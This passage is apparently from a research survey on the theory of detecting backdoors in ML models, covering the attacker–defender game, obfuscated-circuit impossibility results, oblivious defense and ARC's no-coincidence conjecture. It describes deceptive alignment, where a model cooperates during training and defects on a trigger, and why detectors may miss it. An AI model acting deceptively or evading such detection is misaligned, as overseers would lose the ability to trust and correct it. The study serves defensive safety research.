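The defender judges a single input because judging the whole model can be hopeless. An attacker can make a backdoored model look just like a clean one to anyone who doesn't have a triggering input, as cryptographers first showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and later in work such as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Even crude backdoors are hard to rule out in the worst case. One common kind is a small patch of pixels that forces a network to give a certain answer whatever the rest of the image contains.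 *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network has such a patch is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than any problem in NP.

The game is simpler than the vault problem in one respect, because a trigger always changes the output and the defender can win by working out what f would have returned. The vault predictor predicts the footage accurately even when somebody tampers with the cameras, so the defender has no wrong output to find.

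### Why chance picks the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ. Either function could be the original, and in general the defender could not tell which.

It also matters that the attacker commits to f before seeing the trigger x*. Let F consist of the functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and let all inputs be equally likely. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose f to return 1 on x* and f* to return 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. These functions differ on only two inputs. Whichever one the coin selects, the defender receives a function that returns 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input. The defender therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases even with unlimited computing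 power.

Under the actual rules, f already returns 1 on some fixed input a when the trigger x* is drawn at random. Unless x* is a, f returns 0 on x*, so f* must return 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. With 20-bit inputs, this strategy fails about once in a million games.

### A defender with unlimited computing power

How well a defender with unlimited computation can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, a measure of how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For the class of functions that return 1 on only one input, the VC dimension is 1, because no such function returns 1 on two different inputs. For neural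 networks, it is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay on the paper's results.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the constant is 1 and the VC dimension is 1,000. If f* may differ from f on one input in a million, the defender can win 99.9% of games. At one input in 10,000 this drops to 90%, and at one in 1,000 the defender can only guess. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, winning 99% of games would require an ε of 10⁻¹¹. The proof puts the actual constant between roughly 1/2 and 15, so the 99.9% in the example could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.95%.

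The attacker's side of the proof uses a shattered set, which is a set of inputs for which every possible labeling belongs to the class. The attacker labels these inputs at random and then reverses the label of x*. The result is also a random labeling in the class, so it shows no sign of the change. However, f* may differ from f with probability at most ε, so each input in the set can have probability at most ε. The attacker has to put the remaining probability on an input whose label they never reverse, and the attack fails whenever that input is drawn as x*.

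The defender predicts what the original function would have returned on the given input. To do this, they draw a random sample of inputs, label it by running the function they received, and learn from it. If the prediction differs from the received function's actual output, that suggests tampering. When the received function is f*, the sample might include an input on which f* differs from f, which would spoil the prediction. The defender therefore limits the sample to about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that this happens at most a fifth of the time. They repeat the procedure with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

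That leaves ordinary prediction errors. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's optimal method learns from m − 1 examples and errs on a random new input with probability at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension. This bound is an average over inputs, so it wouldn't cover an input that the attacker picked for being hard to predict. It covers x* because x* is drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the method errs at most 0.5% of the time. The analysis of the vote triples this bound on average, to 1.5%, which gives the figure of 98.5%.

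Instead of relearning the function, the defender can draw a random function h from the class and check whether it agrees with the function they received, f′, on the given input. Christiano and colleagues favor functions close to f′ by weighting each h by exp(−m|h − f′|), where |h − f′| is the probability that the two differ on a random input. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any given h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this is e², or about 7.4. So if functions drawn from around f are rarely wrong about x*, functions drawn from around f* are wrong at most 7.4 times as often, even though the attacker designed f* with x* in mind. This guarantee is weaker than the vote's by a logarithmic factor. In practice, though, the defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to a network's weights, which would take much less compute than training many new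 networks.

### Defense in polynomial time

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time algorithm can reach any confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some fixed polynomial p. This bound on ε is needed because even a defender with unlimited computation loses to an attacker who can change too many outputs.

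Every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is also efficiently defendable. Learning here means PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which an algorithm takes random labeled examples and finds, in polynomial time, a rule that is very likely to be right on almost all new inputs. It must do this for every function in the class and every input distribution. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the optimal method and votes as before. The proof uses 922 votes for 99% confidence.

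The reverse is false, at least for an artificial class of 2ⁿ functions whose values are all independent coin flips. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts wins. But an efficient algorithm can't learn the functions, because it can only output a fairly short rule, and almost every random function disagrees with every short rule on about half of all inputs. The proof assumes a random oracle, an imaginary public source of coin flips, because storing all these values would take exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the oracle.

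A variant of the class lets the attacker plant a trigger by giving each function one exception, an input and the value to return for it, written openly in the function's description. The defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception, which takes almost no time, even though learning the functions is as hard as before.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural class. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves.

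To defend decision trees when all inputs are equally likely, run the tree on the given input, count the different bits that it tests along the way, and reject if there are too many. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender wants to win 99% of games, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. The right policy is then to reject any path that tests 17 or more bits, for the following reasons:

1. Ordinary inputs rarely have long paths. A random input reaches a particular leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of bits tested on the way there. If k is at least 17, this is at most 1 in 131,072. There are at most 1,000 leaves, so the chance of reaching any such leaf is below 0.8%.
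2. The trigger can't have a short path in both trees. Consider all the bits that f or f* tests when the input is x*. Any input that matches x* on these bits follows the same path as x* in each tree, so f and f* disagree on it too. If f tests j bits and f* tests k, the trees therefore disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. The rules require this to be below 10⁻¹⁰, so j + k is at least 34.
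3. The trigger probably has a short path in f. The attacker chose f before chance picked x*, so x* is an ordinary random input for f and, by step 1, tests at most 16 bits with a probability of over 99%. In f* it must then test at least 18, and the defender rejects.

In general, for trees with at most s leaves, the defender rejects if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s, and the proof needs ε < δ²/s².

The defender could also have won by using a learning algorithm. Efficient algorithms can learn decision trees if they can choose the inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run it on any input. But these algorithms need many evaluations, whereas counting bits takes one. Christiano and colleagues call a defense like counting bits "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its output on the given input and ignores what the function does on other inputs. Here, the anomalous mechanism is a long path through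 the tree, which ordinary inputs almost never take.

### Two circuits that look the same

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, unrestricted polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. The attacker needs to change the circuit's output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and a polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

In the proof, f is an obfuscated circuit that computes a pseudorandom function, and f* computes the same function except that its output on x* is reversed. To show that the defender can't tell them apart, Christiano and colleagues imagine a third circuit that computes the same function as f, but stores its output on x* as a bit and contains only enough of the secret key to compute the other outputs. Because this circuit and f compute the same function, obfuscation prevents the defender from distinguishing the two.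 The backdoored circuit, f*, differs from the third circuit only in the stored bit. The remaining part of the key doesn't help compute the pseudorandom function's value on x*, so the right bit and the wrong bit look equally random to the defender.

The anomaly is hidden only from defenders with limited computing power. Circuits with million-bit descriptions have a VC dimension of at most a million. With 300-bit inputs and a single changed output, ε is 2⁻³⁰⁰, so a defender with unlimited computing power would lose with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰. A defender with an NP oracle could also win by finding a key whose pseudorandom function matches the circuit on tens of thousands of random inputs, then using that key to compute what the output on x* should have been.

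### The trigger as advice

A detector for any one of these backdoored circuits can simply store the trigger, compare each input with it, and raise the alarm if they match. In the program D(M, a, x), the advice a is the trigger x*, which is only n bits long. (For a circuit without a backdoor, a can be a code that means "no trigger".) So the existence claim (1) holds for this class of circuits. The construction claim (2) fails, because a defender who could efficiently extract the trigger from the circuit would win the game. If the cryptographic assumptions are correct, a detector can therefore exist for every model in a class even though no efficient procedure can construct these detectors, at least when the anomalies are backdoor triggers.

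Seeing the right advice would not help an engineer who had no reason to trust it. In the game, a defender who receives f* also receives x*, the string that the detector would store, and still can't tell the pair apart from a clean circuit with a random input.

Either the trigger or the complete secret key would serve as the missing advice, and whoever made the circuit has both. With the key, a defender can compute the original function and compare the outputs. Because the key existed before the trigger was chosen at random, it would work for any trigger that the attacker might plant later. Recording either one while making the circuit takes almost no work. The theorem therefore leaves open the modified claim (2′), which allows a search during training. It is also consistent with Christiano's earlier reply to Benton that a process able to find an obfuscated circuit should also be able to find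 its key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the obstacle may not arise at all for attackers who can only corrupt training labels.

### Cleaning a model without detecting anything

Someone who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

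The idea comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, then use it again to add the two results. This makes three calls, each on a randomized input, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

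Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. The method estimates the correct output on an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. Testing the model on inputs near x* is unsafe because the attacker could have corrupted the whole neighborhood. The method draws two random points on a line through x*, with each point on its own spread evenly over all possible inputs, so the model is probably right about both. Two points determine a linear function on a line, so the method extends that function to x*, repeats this several times and takes the median. The correction needs no labeled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number proportional to the dimension n. The number of times the method runs the model does not depend on n either. However, small errors grow by a factor proportional to n. A more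 elaborate version reduces this factor to n^0.9 if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

Another method produces an entire clean model. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some set of the bits. If every parity that occurs in the true function has a substantial weight, the defender can list these parities by running the suspect model, because an attacker who changes few outputs cannot add a parity to the list or remove one. The defender then estimates the weights from correctly labeled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the attacker has practically no influence on the clean model.

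This is what Goldwasser and colleagues mean by security. The cleaned model need not match the original on every input, but it must be practically the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. Their setting also reverses some of the roles in the backdoor game:

| | Backdoor game | Oblivious defense |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and the distribution | Attacker | Nature |
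| Who chooses the input to check | Chance | Attacker |
| What the defender sees of the model | Full description | Outputs only |
| Correctly labeled examples | None | Some methods use them |
| Noise in the true labels | None | Allowed |

All these methods require the true function to have some known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for a function with no structure, cleaning a model is no easier than learning the function from scratch. Their methods also require a particular distribution of inputs, because a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that cleaning has no general advantage over learning when the distribution can be anything.

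Oblivious defense doesn't seem to help with sensor tampering, because it only corrects wrong outputs and the vault predictor's footage is accurate.

### Between learning and obfuscation

Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, but classes rich enough for obfuscation are not. Nobody appears to have published an example of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Two research agendas from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Computational Complexity Theory* and *Information Theory and Cryptography*, call finding one a central theoretical challenge.

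If all inputs are equally likely, small decision trees may be easy to defend but hard to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, from random examples, functions that depend on only log n of their n input bits. Every such function has a decision tree with at most n leaves, so if the conjecture is true, small decision trees are not efficiently learnable from random examples. A defender can still protect them in a single evaluation. This would not answer AISI's question, because PAC learning and the full backdoor game both allow any distribution, while the path-counting proof requires the input bits to be independent.

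Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas of polynomial size as a candidate for the general question. These formulas are not efficiently learnable if factoring certain large numbers is hard on average, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* explains. Whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question.

An obvious way to defend formulas would be to look at the values arriving at each gate and reject if some combination is very rare. Thomas Read found an example that defeats this. With four variables, the original formula is x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored formula is

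(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. In the same construction with 100 variables, the formulas still differ on a single input. But on random inputs, every gate of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

Multiplying out the brackets exposes the backdoor. The four-variable formula becomes (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃), and the part in the first pair of brackets causes the wrong output. With 100 variables, the corresponding part is true for only one in 2⁹⁹ inputs. A defense could try to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. But a rewriting method that always gave the same result for equivalent formulas could be used to decide whether two formulas are equivalent, which is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.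 An efficient defense would have to use a less thorough method.

AISI's complexity agenda also suggests limiting the attacker to models that consist of a small circuit on top of parts that nobody fully understands. Most encryption requires large circuits, so the known hardness results for backdoors may not hold for these models.

### Deceptive models as backdoored ones

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops once they are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating. Xu's imagined model that behaves well until day 50 is an example of such a deceptive model.

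ARC argues that if the two models differed on much more than a 1/VC(F) share of the training inputs, ordinary training would expose the differences and remove the bad behavior. So ε should be small enough that, under the statistical theorem, a defender with unlimited computing power can win.

However, ARC does not expect the winning strategies to carry over to deceptive alignment. The vote works because a fresh random sample probably misses a randomly chosen trigger. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, so it is not chosen at random. Training new models on the old one's outputs might also produce deception again, for the same reason the original training did. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in sampling functions near the given one, because this might catch anomalies that are not random changes to a clean model. But ARC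 worries that many methods that favor "normal" functions could also favor deceptive ones.

ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the proof. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers understand so little about the networks they already have. A company that trains its own model can at least observe the whole process. To study how much this helps, ARC suggests changing the game so that the defender can see the attacker's computations, or so that the attacker has limited computing power. It also suggests letting the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs that pass a test requiring a lot of computation.

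Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses. A deceptive model must somehow infer that it is no longer in training, and the mechanism behind this inference would be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. A detector that recognized this mechanism would work even if the trigger were not random. But there are few examples of such defenses to learn from. The defense for decision trees works because the number of bits on a path directly shows how rare the path is. Read's formulas show how easily this information can be obscured in a slightly richer class.

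## Does every surprising behavior have a short explanation that could serve as advice?

Good advice exists for the obfuscated circuits with backdoors because whoever made them chose a trigger and can write it down. Nobody plants a trigger in an ordinary trained model, so the claim that such a model has a detector needs a different justification. ARC is optimistic because it believes, as many mathematicians do, that outrageous coincidences do not happen without a reason.

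Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements*, tries to make sense of this belief. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 3 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of pi. If it made up 11%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, and they see no sign of one, so they expect 10%. Gowers argues that such judgments are mostly about whether a reason is likely to exist. To get from reasons to truth, he uses a "no-miracle" principle, which says that a surprising statement, if sufficiently natural, is true only if it is true for a reason. Doron Zeilberger's *Opinion 90* describes a similar belief as one that most mathematicians take for granted and cannot prove.

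The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal explanation, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Unsurprising facts may have no reason. For example, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote on the website Edge that he believed reversing the digits of a power of two never produces a power of five, and that this is impossible to prove. The digits of large powers of two look random, so an exception would be very unlikely.

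### The conjecture

In February 2025, Eric Neyman presented a precise version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and satisfies two conditions:

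- If C has property P, then V(C, π) = 1 for at least one π of length polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits, chosen at random.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20. The circuit has 60 wires, and 2⁴⁰ of its inputs, about a trillion, end in twenty zeros. If the circuit acts like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻²⁰ of leading to an output that also ends in twenty zeros. We would therefore expect 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such cases. The probability that there are none is about

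(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−1,048,576) ≈ 10^(−455,391).

There are far too few circuits for this to happen by luck. In each of the 400 layers, there are 60! ways to assign the wires and 40,320²⁰ ways to choose the gates, which makes

(60! · 40,320²⁰)^400 ≈ 10^69,612

descriptions of circuits. Many of them describe the same circuit with its gates or wires listed in a different order, and removing these duplicates leaves about 10^56,000. Even with the larger figure, the expected number of circuits that have property P by chance is about 10^(−385,779).

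Yet some circuits do have property P. If one layer negates every bit and the other 399 do nothing, every input that ends in zeros produces an output that ends in ones. This obvious structure explains why the circuit has P. The conjecture formalizes the claim that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that a short string can describe it.

The counting argument works only when n is fairly large. For n = 10, the same estimate puts the probability of P at about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, but there are more than 10^6,000 circuits, so a huge number should have property P by chance, with no structure behind it. This does not contradict the conjecture, because a verifier can check all 2²⁰ relevant inputs of such a small circuit without advice. Neyman reported that in ARC's experiments, small random circuits with property P have very obvious structure, but acknowledged that this leaves the question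 open for large ones.

The estimate also depends on random circuits acting like random permutations. A theorem by Gay, He and colleagues shows that the circuits' outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Independence between the outputs on pairs of inputs is enough to show that P has a probability of at most about one in a million for n = 20. The far smaller figure of 10^(−455,391) is still a heuristic estimate.

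### Two versions that failed

ARC first considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version had two problems:

- Random circuits of this kind do not act like random functions. With enough layers, most of them compute a constant, so always outputting 1 is no surprise.
- The verifier does not need advice. It can run the circuit on a few random or pseudorandom inputs and accept if the output is always 1. A random function would pass twenty such tests about once in a million times.

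The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that the circuit never outputs n zeros. A random function would output n zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ, so a few tests no longer reveal anything. But random circuits still tended to be constant. Reversible circuits solve this problem because they always map different inputs to different outputs.

The choice of gates also matters. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit built only from Toffoli gates, a standard type of reversible gate, always maps the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit has property P, so the conjecture would be trivially true for these circuits. ARC's circuits avoid this because their gates can apply any reversible operation on three bits.

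### The difference between 99% and 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. The proof starts with any circuit C that has n input bits and one output bit, and uses it to build a reversible circuit C′ that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and negates every bit of z if C(x) = 0.

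An input to C′ ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output equals the input and so also ends in n zeros, which means C′ does not have property P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C′ has property P exactly when C outputs 0 on every input, meaning C is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote on the reduction has "satisfiable" here, apparently by mistake, since "unsatisfiable" is what gives coNP-hardness.

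Suppose V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever advice it received. Any advice π that V accepted would then be a short, checkable proof that the circuit has P. Together with the reduction, this would give every unsatisfiable circuit a short proof of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a verifier exists. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and ARC agrees.

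The 99% version is weaker because V may accept some circuits that lack P. It only has to detect structure that could lead to P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. Whether it has P depends on only 2ⁿ cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the probability that it has P is about 1/e, or 37%. Presumably V cannot distinguish the circuits of this kind that have P from those that don't. Since it must accept the ones that do, it should accept them all, including the 63% that don't. These errors do little harm, because very few random circuits leave their first n bits unchanged.

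The advice in this example is a heuristic argument rather than a proof. A plausible estimate starts by assuming that the cases are independent, an approach that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) tries to make rigorous. Without advice, the estimated probability of P is e^(−2ⁿ). Advice that points out the untouched bits raises the estimate to 1/e, so P is no longer surprising.

The 99% figure is fairly arbitrary. ARC suspects that the conjecture would still hold if V rejected all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to reduce the fraction of mistakes to any fixed level under an additional assumption.

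A circuit is a false positive if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. That advice, together with an input that violates P, is a short proof that the circuit is a false positive. An efficient translation f can therefore turn any circuit C into another circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. De Bona's new verifier requires good advice for both C and f(C). If C has P, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) also has P and both pieces of advice exist. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, so C passes only if V wrongly accepts f(C) too.

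The additional assumption is that V catches at least a fixed share of the false positives this way. If each round removed a tenth of them, 88 rounds would reduce the rate from 1% to below one in a million, though the advice might become very long. According to a reply under *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, there is no clear reason for this assumption to be true. V's guarantee covers random circuits, but the circuits f produces are not random. De Bona was inclined to think the conjecture itself is false.

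### Triangles, transformers and random networks

Before turning to circuits, ARC proved a no-coincidence principle for triangles in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each pair from different groups is connected with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000 and a probability of 1%, we expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph counts as an outrageous coincidence if it has noticeably more than n^1.75 triangles, which is ten million in this example.

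For every such graph with large enough n, there is advice that makes a linear-time verifier accept, while a random graph almost never has such advice. (A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles itself.) The advice can be simple because such an excess of triangles must appear either in easy counts, such as the number of connections at each point, or in an unusual pattern of connections between two of the groups. One number per point is enough to exhibit that pattern. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are like determinants without the minus signs. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to be interesting.

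One reader sketched a version closer to real models, using transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The surprising property is low average loss when predicting text from some computable process. The verifier should accept every transformer with this property when given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random transformers. A few test inputs are enough to estimate average loss well, so a verifier could probably do without advice, as it could in ARC's first version, although the reader argued that a few inputs cannot refute a claim about average loss.

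Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which random neural networks are suitable. The network's outputs on different inputs should be nearly independent, which depends on the activation function, the function each neuron applies. For very wide networks with random Gaussian weights, they used a standard approximation to prove that the correlation between outputs fades with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs.

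The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average is about 0.4. The correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs rises to about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 in a deep network. Such a network gives almost the same output for every input. Subtracting the average (exactly 1/√(2π)) from the ReLU function solves the problem. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve symmetric around zero, needs no correction.

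In their version of the conjecture, a random tanh network has n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that the outputs are never all negative. These numbers seem to be a mistake. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. In a talk, Aaronson avoids the problem by using 2n input bits, which brings the probability of the property back to e^(−2ⁿ).

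Even with this correction, the theorem is weaker support for the neural version of the conjecture than the corresponding result is for the reversible-circuit version. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small in networks of polynomial size, whereas it is exponentially small in reversible circuits. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

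### Inscrutable reasons

Aaronson is skeptical in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the published version of the talk. He suspects that a network with the surprising property may, by default, have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Deliberately obfuscating a circuit would not necessarily refute the conjecture. If someone takes a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason and scrambles it into a circuit C that looks random, the advice can contain the original circuit, the explanation for it and the random choices used to scramble it. V then repeats the scrambling and checks that the result is C. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating reversible circuits through many small, random changes that preserve what the circuit computes. For this method, the advice could list the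 changes, each of which is easy to check. The main threat to the conjecture is therefore a circuit that nobody obfuscated and whose property has no short explanation.

Another objection comes from logic. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and one of ARC's readers argued that some of these statements must look like outrageous coincidences. The reader also cited Stephen Wolfram's view that the behavior of simple programs often has no explanation shorter than the computation itself. If an arbitrary program runs for 15,000 steps without stopping, there may be nothing to explain.

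ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument and that the principle covers only sufficiently surprising facts. Jacob Hilton explained that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of these needs a reason. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is still improbable after we account for the number of places where it could have happened. For n = 20, specifying a circuit takes about 231,000 bits, while P has a probability of about 2^(−1,500,000). The reader was not convinced, because any system of heuristic arguments has its own limits.

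Settling the question will be hard in either direction. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true (as long as property P is rare), so refuting it would prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that the complexity classes P and NP differ. One reader argued that nobody could prove that a counterexample works, because it would be an infinite family of circuits, and a proof that all of them have property P could serve as the advice for each one. Neyman replied that a refutation might avoid this problem by showing that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying which one.

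The conjecture may be true but have no proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot rule out that some circuit has property P by chance, however implausible that is. It still hopes to find a specific verifier that probably works. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation, and ARC's recent posts are mostly about a related idea, the matching sampling principle.

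### From an explanation to a detector

The verifier V resembles Razborov and Rudich's natural properties in reverse, although nobody seems to have published this comparison. A natural property accepts many random functions and rejects every function with a small circuit. Given the right advice, V accepts every circuit with a certain surprising property and rejects almost all random circuits. The natural proofs barrier does not apply to V because V takes the circuit itself as input, along with advice about it. But as with hidden rules in a model's behavior, short evidence can show that structure is present but generally cannot show that it is absent.

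Acceptance by V is also weak evidence of safety. In Aaronson's version, an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, so a network with the surprising property never causes one. A network that V accepts has some structure that might make it safe, but it could still be unsafe, like the 63% of circuits in the earlier example that V should accept although they lack property P. The limit on mistakes applies only to random circuits, not to trained models or circuits chosen by an attacker.

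An engineer might have a correct explanation of a model's usual behavior and still not know whether it applies to a particular input. For example, Fermat's little theorem is a short explanation of why every prime passes the Fermat test. But to find out whether it covers 561, we have to know whether 561 is prime, which is the question the detector was supposed to answer. The existence claim (1) for detectors doesn't follow from the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns one property of a whole circuit, while a detector has to separate two mechanisms on a single input. A proof of the conjecture would still make it more plausible that useful advice exists.

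The conjecture also leaves open how to find π. If a structured circuit were scrambled to look random, no efficient algorithm could extract π from it, even if the person who scrambled it could easily write π down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a separate proposal for building an explanation during training. David Matolcsi worked at ARC for more than a year and became skeptical of its agenda. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a plan for an algorithm that builds an explanation piece by piece with limited compute. The algorithm would have to decide which parts of the model's behavior are worth explaining, and Matolcsi considers this problem crucial, extremely hard and unsolved.

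## Can the training process supply the advice a detector needs?

Claim (2′) is that a search during training, using about as much compute as the training itself, could find the advice a detector needs. Christiano's argument for it is that if the advice is no larger than the model, finding it should be no harder than finding the model, so one could search for both at the same time.

### Searching for a model and its explanation together

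Christiano made the argument in ARC's 2022 *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, where the advice is an explanation of the model's behavior. The argument assumes a formal definition of an explanation and a fast program that scores candidates, neither of which existed. With both, finding an explanation would be an ordinary search for a higher score, much as training improves a model's predictions. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a human. An explanation of why GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, tends to use the words "happy" and "smile" together could have as many parameters as the model itself.

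An exhaustive search over models that take b bits to write down needs at most 2ᵇ attempts, and an exhaustive search over explanations of at most b bits needs no more. If scoring an explanation takes about as much compute as testing a model, adding the second search at most doubles the total compute.

Nobody finds large models by exhaustive search, however. Local search, which is somewhat more realistic, tries random changes to the current model and keeps one that reduces the loss, the measure of the model's errors. If each useful change takes 20 bits to specify, random guessing finds one in about a million attempts, so a training run of 1,000 improvements takes about a billion attempts. An exhaustive search for the same 20,000 bits would take up to 2^20,000 attempts.

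The explanation can keep up with the model only if a change of at most about 20 bits turns a good explanation at step N into a good explanation at step N + 1. If a single step required a change of 60 bits, finding it would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, a billion times as many as in the entire training run. So the finished explanation must be small, and it must also be possible to build it in small steps that each improve the score.

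Real training uses gradient descent, which computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters at once. The computation this takes doesn't depend on the number of possible changes, so the counting argument no longer applies. Christiano thought that if the argument worked for local search, it would very plausibly work for gradient descent, but he did not prove this. One difficulty is that gradient descent needs a score that improves gradually. A cryptographic key with 255 of its 256 bits correct usually decrypts a message to gibberish, so a score based on the decrypted text wouldn't guide gradient descent toward the correct key.

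### Patterns longer than the rules

Christiano gave a counterexample to the assumption that explanations are smaller than models. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. A model that had learned only the rules would then be smaller than the explanation of its predictions.

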